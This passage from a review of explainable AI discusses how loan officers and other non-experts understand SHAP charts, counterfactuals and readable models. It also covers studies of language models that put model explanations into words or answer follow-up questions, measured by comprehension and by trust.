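| Comparison (bar chart) | The average applicant scores 40. Compared with that, this applicant's income added 17.5 points and her payment record 12.5. |
| What the model did not consider | Savings, job security and the reasons for the late payments. |
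| What the score cannot tell you | Whether a higher income would make her more likely to repay. |

The officer can now see why two positive numbers led to a refusal, and she can check facts such as whether the applicant paid the March bill late. She may also know something that isn't in the model's data, for example that the applicant has a permanent job and large savings.

This version is longer, and nobody has tested it. The counterfactual is the most doubtful part, because "What if?" explanations lowered comprehension among HR managers who knew little about AI. But those managers saw a ranking, in which an applicant's place also depends on the other applicants, and they weren't shown a score or a cut-off, so the sentence about £42,000 may be easier to understand. The bank should check this by asking its own officers questions with right and wrong answers. It should also give them old files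 on which the model is known to have been wrong, and count how many errors they catch with each version.

### Does simplifying make an explanation less faithful?

An explanation can be written for non-experts without misdescribing the model. All the numbers in the rewritten version come from the model or from SHAP, and replacing "income = −0.4" with "£38,000 a year" changes only the wording. Developers have more reason to object that an explanation misdescribes the model when the team leaves out inputs. The example has two inputs, but a real credit model might have 20, and few officers would read 20 bars.

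The team could choose understandable inputs before training the model, which may make the model less accurate. Or the team could train the model on all the inputs and show officers only the ones they understand. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge that hiding inputs makes the explanation less authentic, because an input that mattered may be missing. As a compromise, the software could show the largest shares and the total of the rest, as in "15 other inputs: −3 points". But −3 could be the sum of +20 and −23, so the software should also show any single input with a large effect.

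It may be worth leaving out some detail, because a faithful explanation doesn't help someone who can't understand it. One of Evite and colleagues' interviewees gave the practitioner's view: "if I cannot communicate what I'm doing [...] no one will consume it".

However, a team should never replace an input with a more acceptable one in an explanation. People trusted the misleading explanation in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment because it did this. If a credit model uses postcodes, the explanation has to show the officer postcodes, even if "neighbourhood stability" would be easier to accept.

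### Why not use a model that people can read directly?

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid these compromises. She argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, the bank could use the explanation instead. She wants organisations to use models simple enough to read for important decisions.

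She also disputes that this makes predictions worse when the data are a table of meaningful inputs. One of her examples is a model that predicts a defendant will be arrested again if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The model was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used.

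Rudin's argument applies most directly to methods such as LIME, which imitate the model with a simpler formula, and less to counterfactuals, which the software gets by running the model itself. With a simple model, the officer also wouldn't need to learn about baselines and averages over orders, and she could check its answer by hand. Some banks may have to use simple models anyway, since two of Evite and colleagues' interviewees reported that European banking authorities do not accept black-box models for making decisions.

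Readable models take developers time to build, and a bank that buys its model from a supplier may not be able to replace it with a readable one. Readable models are also harder to build for images, because a reader can't interpret a single pixel.

People misread simple models too. Xuan and colleagues showed participants a whole model, as a decision tree or a short equation, and they still misjudged half of the statements about its content. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues displayed the full formula of a model that estimated property prices. People could predict the model's output better when it had only two inputs, but seeing the formula made them worse at noticing its serious mistakes. Kalff and Simbeck's ranking criteria were also short, readable rules, but they lowered comprehension in every group of HR managers.

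Rudin is still right that a readable model removes one source of error. An officer who misreads a rule can look at it again, and a bank can teach its officers one fixed set of rules, whereas SHAP shares differ for every applicant. But a readable model needs most of the same design work. Even with three simple rules, a loan officer has to know what "payment record" includes, and she can't tell from the rules whether the bank recorded the March bill correctly.

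## Can language models make explanations understandable to non-experts?

Language models can make explanations feel easier to understand, and in one experiment a chatbot taught people to notice what a chart leaves out. It is much less clear whether they help people make better decisions. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. The loan officer's bank could use one in three ways, and each could mislead her about how a decision was made.

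| What the language model does | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a computed explanation into words | It turns "income +17.5, payment record +12.5" into a paragraph | SHAP may describe the credit model badly, and the language model may misread SHAP's result or add to it |
| Answers questions by running explanation software | The officer asks what a higher income would do, and the credit model scores the applicant again | The language model may misunderstand the question, run the wrong calculation or misreport the right one |
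| Gives reasons for its own answer | The officer asks a chatbot whether to lend, and it answers "no" with reasons | The reasons may have little to do with what produced the answer |

The bank can compare the language model's text with the numbers when ordinary software calculates the explanation, but it has no such numbers when a chatbot justifies its own answer.

### Putting a chart into words

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes software that sends a SHAP chart to ChatGPT and displays the written explanation it returns. Developers can supply plain names for the inputs, say what the model being explained is for, and choose a general or an expert reader. The software also sends the SHAP values as a table, so that ChatGPT doesn't have to read them from the chart. Each explanation takes about 15 seconds and costs less than two cents.

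In early trials, ChatGPT sometimes confused the waterfall plot's symbol for the average prediction with its symbol for the prediction in the case at hand. In the bank's example, the officer would read that the applicant scored 40, when 40 is the average and the applicant scored 70. Dwiyanti and colleagues therefore added definitions of the symbols to ChatGPT's instructions. That should make the mistake rarer, but an officer who needs the text because she can't read the chart is unlikely to notice it.

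A text can also be accurate and still go beyond the chart. An example in *ContextualSHAP* explains a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. The bar chart shows how much each test matters to the model. The text adds that high levels of the enzyme AST might indicate liver damage, which comes from medical knowledge, not from the chart. A reader could easily take it as a description of what the model does with high levels. A credit explanation that added "a high income shows that an applicant can afford to repay" would have the same fault, because it would confidently draw an out-of-scope inference for the officer.

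In surveys and interviews, users found the texts from *ContextualSHAP* easier to understand than charts alone, a result the paper calls preliminary. *Mind the XAI Gap* (Paraschou and colleagues, 2026) compared generated explanations with LIME in a study with 56 people. The generated explanations scored higher for ease of use, efficiency, clarity and human-friendliness, according to *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. These ratings don't measure whether a text is accurate, for example whether it has mixed up 40 and 70.

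### Seven charts, with and without text

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* reports a larger and more careful experiment with 128 people recruited online in August 2026, 89% of whom had a bachelor's or master's degree. They saw seven charts from published studies on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. The charts included SHAP and LIME results, partial dependence plots and a saliency map. Everyone saw each chart twice, once without a text and once with a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the participants went through all seven charts without the texts first, and the other half started with the texts.

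The researchers asked six language models to describe the charts and chose the one that made the fewest errors. They also gave it details of the model behind each chart, because texts written with this context came closest to experts' explanations.

After each chart, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction. With the texts, average perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points to 3.96, and trust rose by 0.26 points to 4.01.

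Individual results varied a lot around these averages. Perceived understanding rose for 56% of participants, stayed the same for 19% and fell for 26%. The median gain was 0.14 points, equivalent to rating one of the seven charts one point higher.

The experiment did not test comprehension, so a participant who misread a chart more confidently would count as having improved. The researchers acknowledge that the texts may have helped people understand or only created an illusion of understanding. They recommend that organisations test comprehension and error detection before using such texts for important decisions.

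The time people spent on each page is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. The text about the circuit board is roughly 200 words long, which would take most adults more than half a minute to read. The median time on that page, including answering both questions, was 14.8 seconds with the text and 16.0 seconds without it. Yet this chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding of the seven, at 0.53 points. Many participants can't have read the whole text, so they may have felt better informed after glancing at its headings, or simply because there was an explanation. A group given text of the same length with no useful content would have helped settle this.

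In an earlier run of the same study, 63 participants saw texts by an older model, GPT-4o, and spent almost twice as long on pages with text as on pages without it. Their ratings rose slightly more than in the later run, by 0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust. The researchers report the difference in reading time but don't try to explain it.

### Should the texts have raised trust?

A text that helps people judge a model should raise their trust in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. In this experiment, average trust rose for all seven charts. The researchers didn't compare trust in correct and wrong predictions, so the results don't show whether the extra trust was justified.

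The texts may also have encouraged trust directly. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to finish by saying how the chart helps users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The circuit-board text therefore ended with the gain in accuracy from Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment. That figure describes how well inspectors worked with heatmaps, not whether the model was right about this board.

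Two of the seven texts contained favourable figures like this, and one contained an unfavourable figure. When the researchers left out the two favourable texts, trust still rose by 0.21 points, so the favourable figures explain little of the gain. But the other texts came from the same instructions, which included an instruction to end with a benefit.

Showing everyone both versions also creates a problem, because people who see a chart with and without a text can guess which version the researchers expect them to prefer. The researchers therefore made a second comparison using only the first seven charts that each person saw. The gain in perceived understanding was again 0.35 points, but the gain in trust was only 0.10 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). This comparison is less precise and doesn't rule out a true gain of 0.26, but it means the evidence on trust depends on people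 who had seen both versions.

These participants' knowledge of XAI is hard to judge. Among the 128 participants, 59% said they used XAI tools at least weekly, which seems very high for people recruited from a general online panel. Some may have counted ordinary chatbots as XAI tools. The texts raised ratings most among people who said they rarely used XAI tools, but if many participants misunderstood the question, that result doesn't show that the texts work best for non-experts.

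More worryingly, trust rose by 0.42 points among people with a master's degree or higher and by 0.16 among everyone else, while the two groups' gains in perceived understanding didn't differ reliably. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the difference in trust may not hold up. If it does, fluent text is most likely to raise the trust of educated professionals.

### Answering the next question

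Readers can't get answers to follow-up questions from a fixed text. In one experiment, participants chatted about an AI explanation with a human expert they thought was a computer. The conversations improved their comprehension and use of the explanations. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on that earlier experiment by replacing the expert with a language model called EMCEE.

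The researchers had only 60 conversations with the human expert, too few to train the language model, so they had it generate thousands of conversations about explanations, used a second program to remove false statements, and trained the model on the rest. The second program classified 79.5% of test sentences correctly, so some false statements probably remained in the training data.

EMCEE answers from its training and from a description of the explanation on the screen. It can explain what the colours on a saliency map mean. But Zhang and colleagues don't describe it as running any explanation software, so if someone asked how covering part of the photograph would change the result, its answer would be a guess.

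Sixty students and staff, in subjects ranging from accountancy to sociology, took part. They saw five photographs that three image-recognition models had all classified the same way. Only the explanations differed, and participants picked the model they thought would be most accurate on new photographs. Then 20 talked to EMCEE, 20 talked to the language model it was based on, and 20 spent 15 minutes studying the explanation alone. Afterwards, everyone chose again. The groups improved by different amounts (p = 0.007), and the people who had talked to EMCEE did best.

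Unlike a rating, this task has a right answer. But the researchers chose photographs for which the more accurate models had more sensible explanations, because they wanted to test people's understanding rather than the explanations. A participant could succeed by learning to choose the model that highlights the most relevant parts of the picture. That rule would be dangerous in a bank, because a bad model can come with a reasonable explanation, as Lakkaraju and Bastani showed with their bail model. The study was also small. Each participant saw one of four explanation methods, so there were only five people for each combination of method and group.

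### Why more explanations don't undo a misreading

The interviews in *Explanation Navigator* suggest that when a chart can't answer the officer's question, it often doesn't help to show her one that can. The researchers interviewed nine people for over an hour each. They had all applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The interviews were about a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit from 0 to 100 and approved those with 50 or more. An applicant called Alex had scored 31.

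Participants saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and ICE curves, one at a time. For each, they answered four questions:

- Which three inputs affected Alex's score most?
- Did a particular input help or hurt his score?
- Would his score go up or down if that input increased?
- What could he change to reach 50?

No single explanation contains the answers to all four questions. Participants mostly understood the information an explanation gave them. When the answer was missing, they seldom noticed and instead made up a rule for inferring it from the information they had. Seven of the nine assumed the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important. Four thought the SHAP shares showed which way to change an input. All nine ranked the inputs by the shape of their ICE curves. One concluded that Alex's record of paying on time had mattered most because its curve was the steepest.

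The mistake about steep curves is easy to make, and a little algebra shows why it is wrong. Take the simplest kind of credit model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the inputs are independent of one another, the SHAP share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the slope of the ICE curve, $x_i$ the applicant's value and $\bar{x}_i$ the average value. Suppose each late payment costs ten points, and the applicant has made two late payments, exactly the average number. The curve is steep, but the share is 10 × 0 = 0. The slope shows what a change would do, while the share also depends on how far the applicant is from the average.

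Next, the researchers showed participants all three explanations side by side, so every answer was on the screen. They tended to stick with the explanation they liked best. If another one seemed to agree with their misreading, they treated it as confirmation, and if it conflicted, some ignored it.

Finally, participants talked to a chatbot that ran the right calculation for each question. They got correct information, but many kept their mistaken view of the original chart. One still believed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the important ones, even after reading about SHAP. The chatbot had never told them why they couldn't answer their question from the original chart.

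The researchers call such explanations *leaky*. The term comes from software engineering, where a simplification leaks if people have to know the details it hides to use it properly. An explanation leaks when a reader needs to know how it was made to tell whether a conclusion follows from it. The same explanation can leak for some questions but not others. The officer can see from the SHAP shares that income counted most without knowing how the software averages over orders. But if she asks whether a pay rise would help, she has to know that the software never tried a higher income.

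This idea combines two explanations for why people misread charts, that the reader is at fault and that the chart is. The chart leaves out how it was made, and the reader guesses the missing information.

It also raises a doubt about the rewritten credit explanation, which puts a counterfactual next to a bar chart. The officer might take the £42,000 in the counterfactual as proof that the bars show what to change. But she would see both from the start, whereas the nine participants had already formed their misreadings before they saw the explanations together. Nine interviews also can't show how common the problem is.

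### A chatbot that corrects the reader

The researchers then built a chatbot to correct misreadings, which they also called the Explanation Navigator. Suppose the officer is looking at the SHAP chart and asks, "Would this applicant score higher if she earned more?" The Navigator takes four steps:

1. It works out what the officer wants to know, which is the effect of a change in income.
2. It checks whether the SHAP chart contains the answer, using notes on the purpose, construction and limits of each explanation method.
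3. It tells her that the chart can't answer this, and why: the shares compare the applicant's present income with the average and don't test any other income.
4. It runs the software for an explanation that does contain the answer, such as an ICE curve, and explains why this one is suitable.

If the chart already contains the answer, the Navigator gives it. A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the questions and writes the replies, but ordinary software calculates every explanation. The design follows research on teaching, which found that people give up a misconception more readily when a text names it, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative.

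The researchers tested the Navigator on 316 people recruited online, 71% of whom said they had less than moderate knowledge of AI. Half worked with SHAP charts and half with ICE curves, and each half had three groups. The first group saw the charts with a short note on what they show. The second could also use a limited version of the Navigator, which flagged questions that couldn't be answered from a chart but didn't offer another explanation. The third had the full Navigator. Everyone practised on two applicants, and the groups with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each.

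The researchers then took the chatbots away and tested everyone on two new applicants. The chart contained the answers to four of the ten questions. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Chart only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: answer in the chart | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP: "cannot tell" | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
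| SHAP: all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| ICE: "cannot tell" | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| ICE: all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

For ICE curves, the full Navigator also raised the score by 13.4 points over the chart alone on questions whose answer was in the chart.

(Two of the SHAP totals don't fit the figures above them. Four questions at 67.6% and six at 28.7% average 44.3%, not 49.3%, and by the same arithmetic the Navigator's total should be 71.6%. The gain is about 27 points either way.)

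These are large improvements in comprehension, and the test was demanding because people had to manage without help. The middle column also comes closest to testing specific warnings. Telling people what a chart can't show, at the moment they ask about it, raised correct "cannot tell" answers by about 20 points. Following the warning with the missing information raised them by another 16 points for SHAP and 26 for ICE. A bank should therefore supply the missing information as well as the warning.

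Part of the gain over the chart alone may come from the instructions. The researchers told only the groups with a chatbot to find out what the chart "can or cannot provide", and suggested questions close to those in the test. These groups also took about 16 minutes over the whole study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot. But they did no worse, and mostly better, on questions that had an answer in the chart, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. The group with the full Navigator also did better than the group with the limited version, and the instructions can't account for that difference because they were the same for both.

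The experiment also had no group using an ordinary chatbot, one that runs the right calculation but doesn't correct the reader. The only evidence that such a chatbot isn't enough comes from the nine interviews. Participants were tested right after practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether a loan officer would remember the limits of a SHAP chart a month later.

The Navigator also makes mistakes. The researchers checked 100 of the participants' questions by hand and found that the language model had chosen the right tool for 83. For the other 17, users could have received an answer to a different question. This kind of mistake is hard to spot because the answer is still calculated correctly.

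Ratings alone would not have shown most of the Navigator's benefit. It more than doubled correct "cannot tell" answers, but people didn't find the charts significantly easier to understand. People who used the limited version rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than people without a chatbot did, probably because they had learned what was missing from it. The texts in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* had nearly the opposite effect to the Navigator, raising perceived understanding without any evidence of better comprehension.

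Neither experiment measured decisions. An officer who knows that a SHAP chart can't show the effect of a pay rise is less likely to give an applicant bad advice, but knowing this may not help her decide on the loan.

### When a chatbot justifies its own answer

The officer could also skip the credit model, give a chatbot the applicant's file and ask whether to lend. The reply might discuss income and late payments and read much like the text explaining a SHAP chart. But the chatbot would have generated its reasons as it generates any other text, without calculating each factor's share or testing a different income. Those reasons could justify refusing a loan without being what led to this refusal. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* similarly argues that when language models explain other models directly, without a method such as SHAP, their explanations don't faithfully reflect how those models work.

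A bank can partly test whether a language model's reasons are faithful, for example by submitting the same file again with a different postcode. If the answer changes and neither set of reasons mentions the postcode, the reasons have left out something that mattered. Such tests can't prove that the reasons are faithful, because the bank would have to think of every detail that might matter.

Unfaithful reasons can still be useful if the reader can check them. When a chatbot writes that the applicant made a late payment in March, the officer can look it up, whether or not the payment affected the chatbot's answer. This may be part of why such explanations can help professionals. According to *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer et al., 2026) found that written explanations from a language model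 improved diagnoses. But an average improvement doesn't show what happens when the language model is wrong.

Written reasons can persuade people of wrong answers. Spillner and colleagues' participants without AI experience deferred to text explanations about as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. In Schmitt and colleagues' study, crowd workers followed well-written explanations of false ratings. These explanations didn't come from a chatbot defending its own answer, but a chatbot's reasons are at least as fluent. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* also warns that explanations can cause overreliance, and its references include *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025).

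An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the advice it comes with is correct. Morrison and colleagues studied this situation in *The impact of imperfect XAI on human-AI decision-making* (2024). According to the summary in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, people picked up faulty reasoning from the explanations and kept using it after they stopped working with the AI. For example, a chatbot might correctly advise a loan officer to reject an applicant, but wrongly explain that people with two existing loans rarely repay. The officer would make the right decision about this applicant, but might then reject the next one for having two loans.
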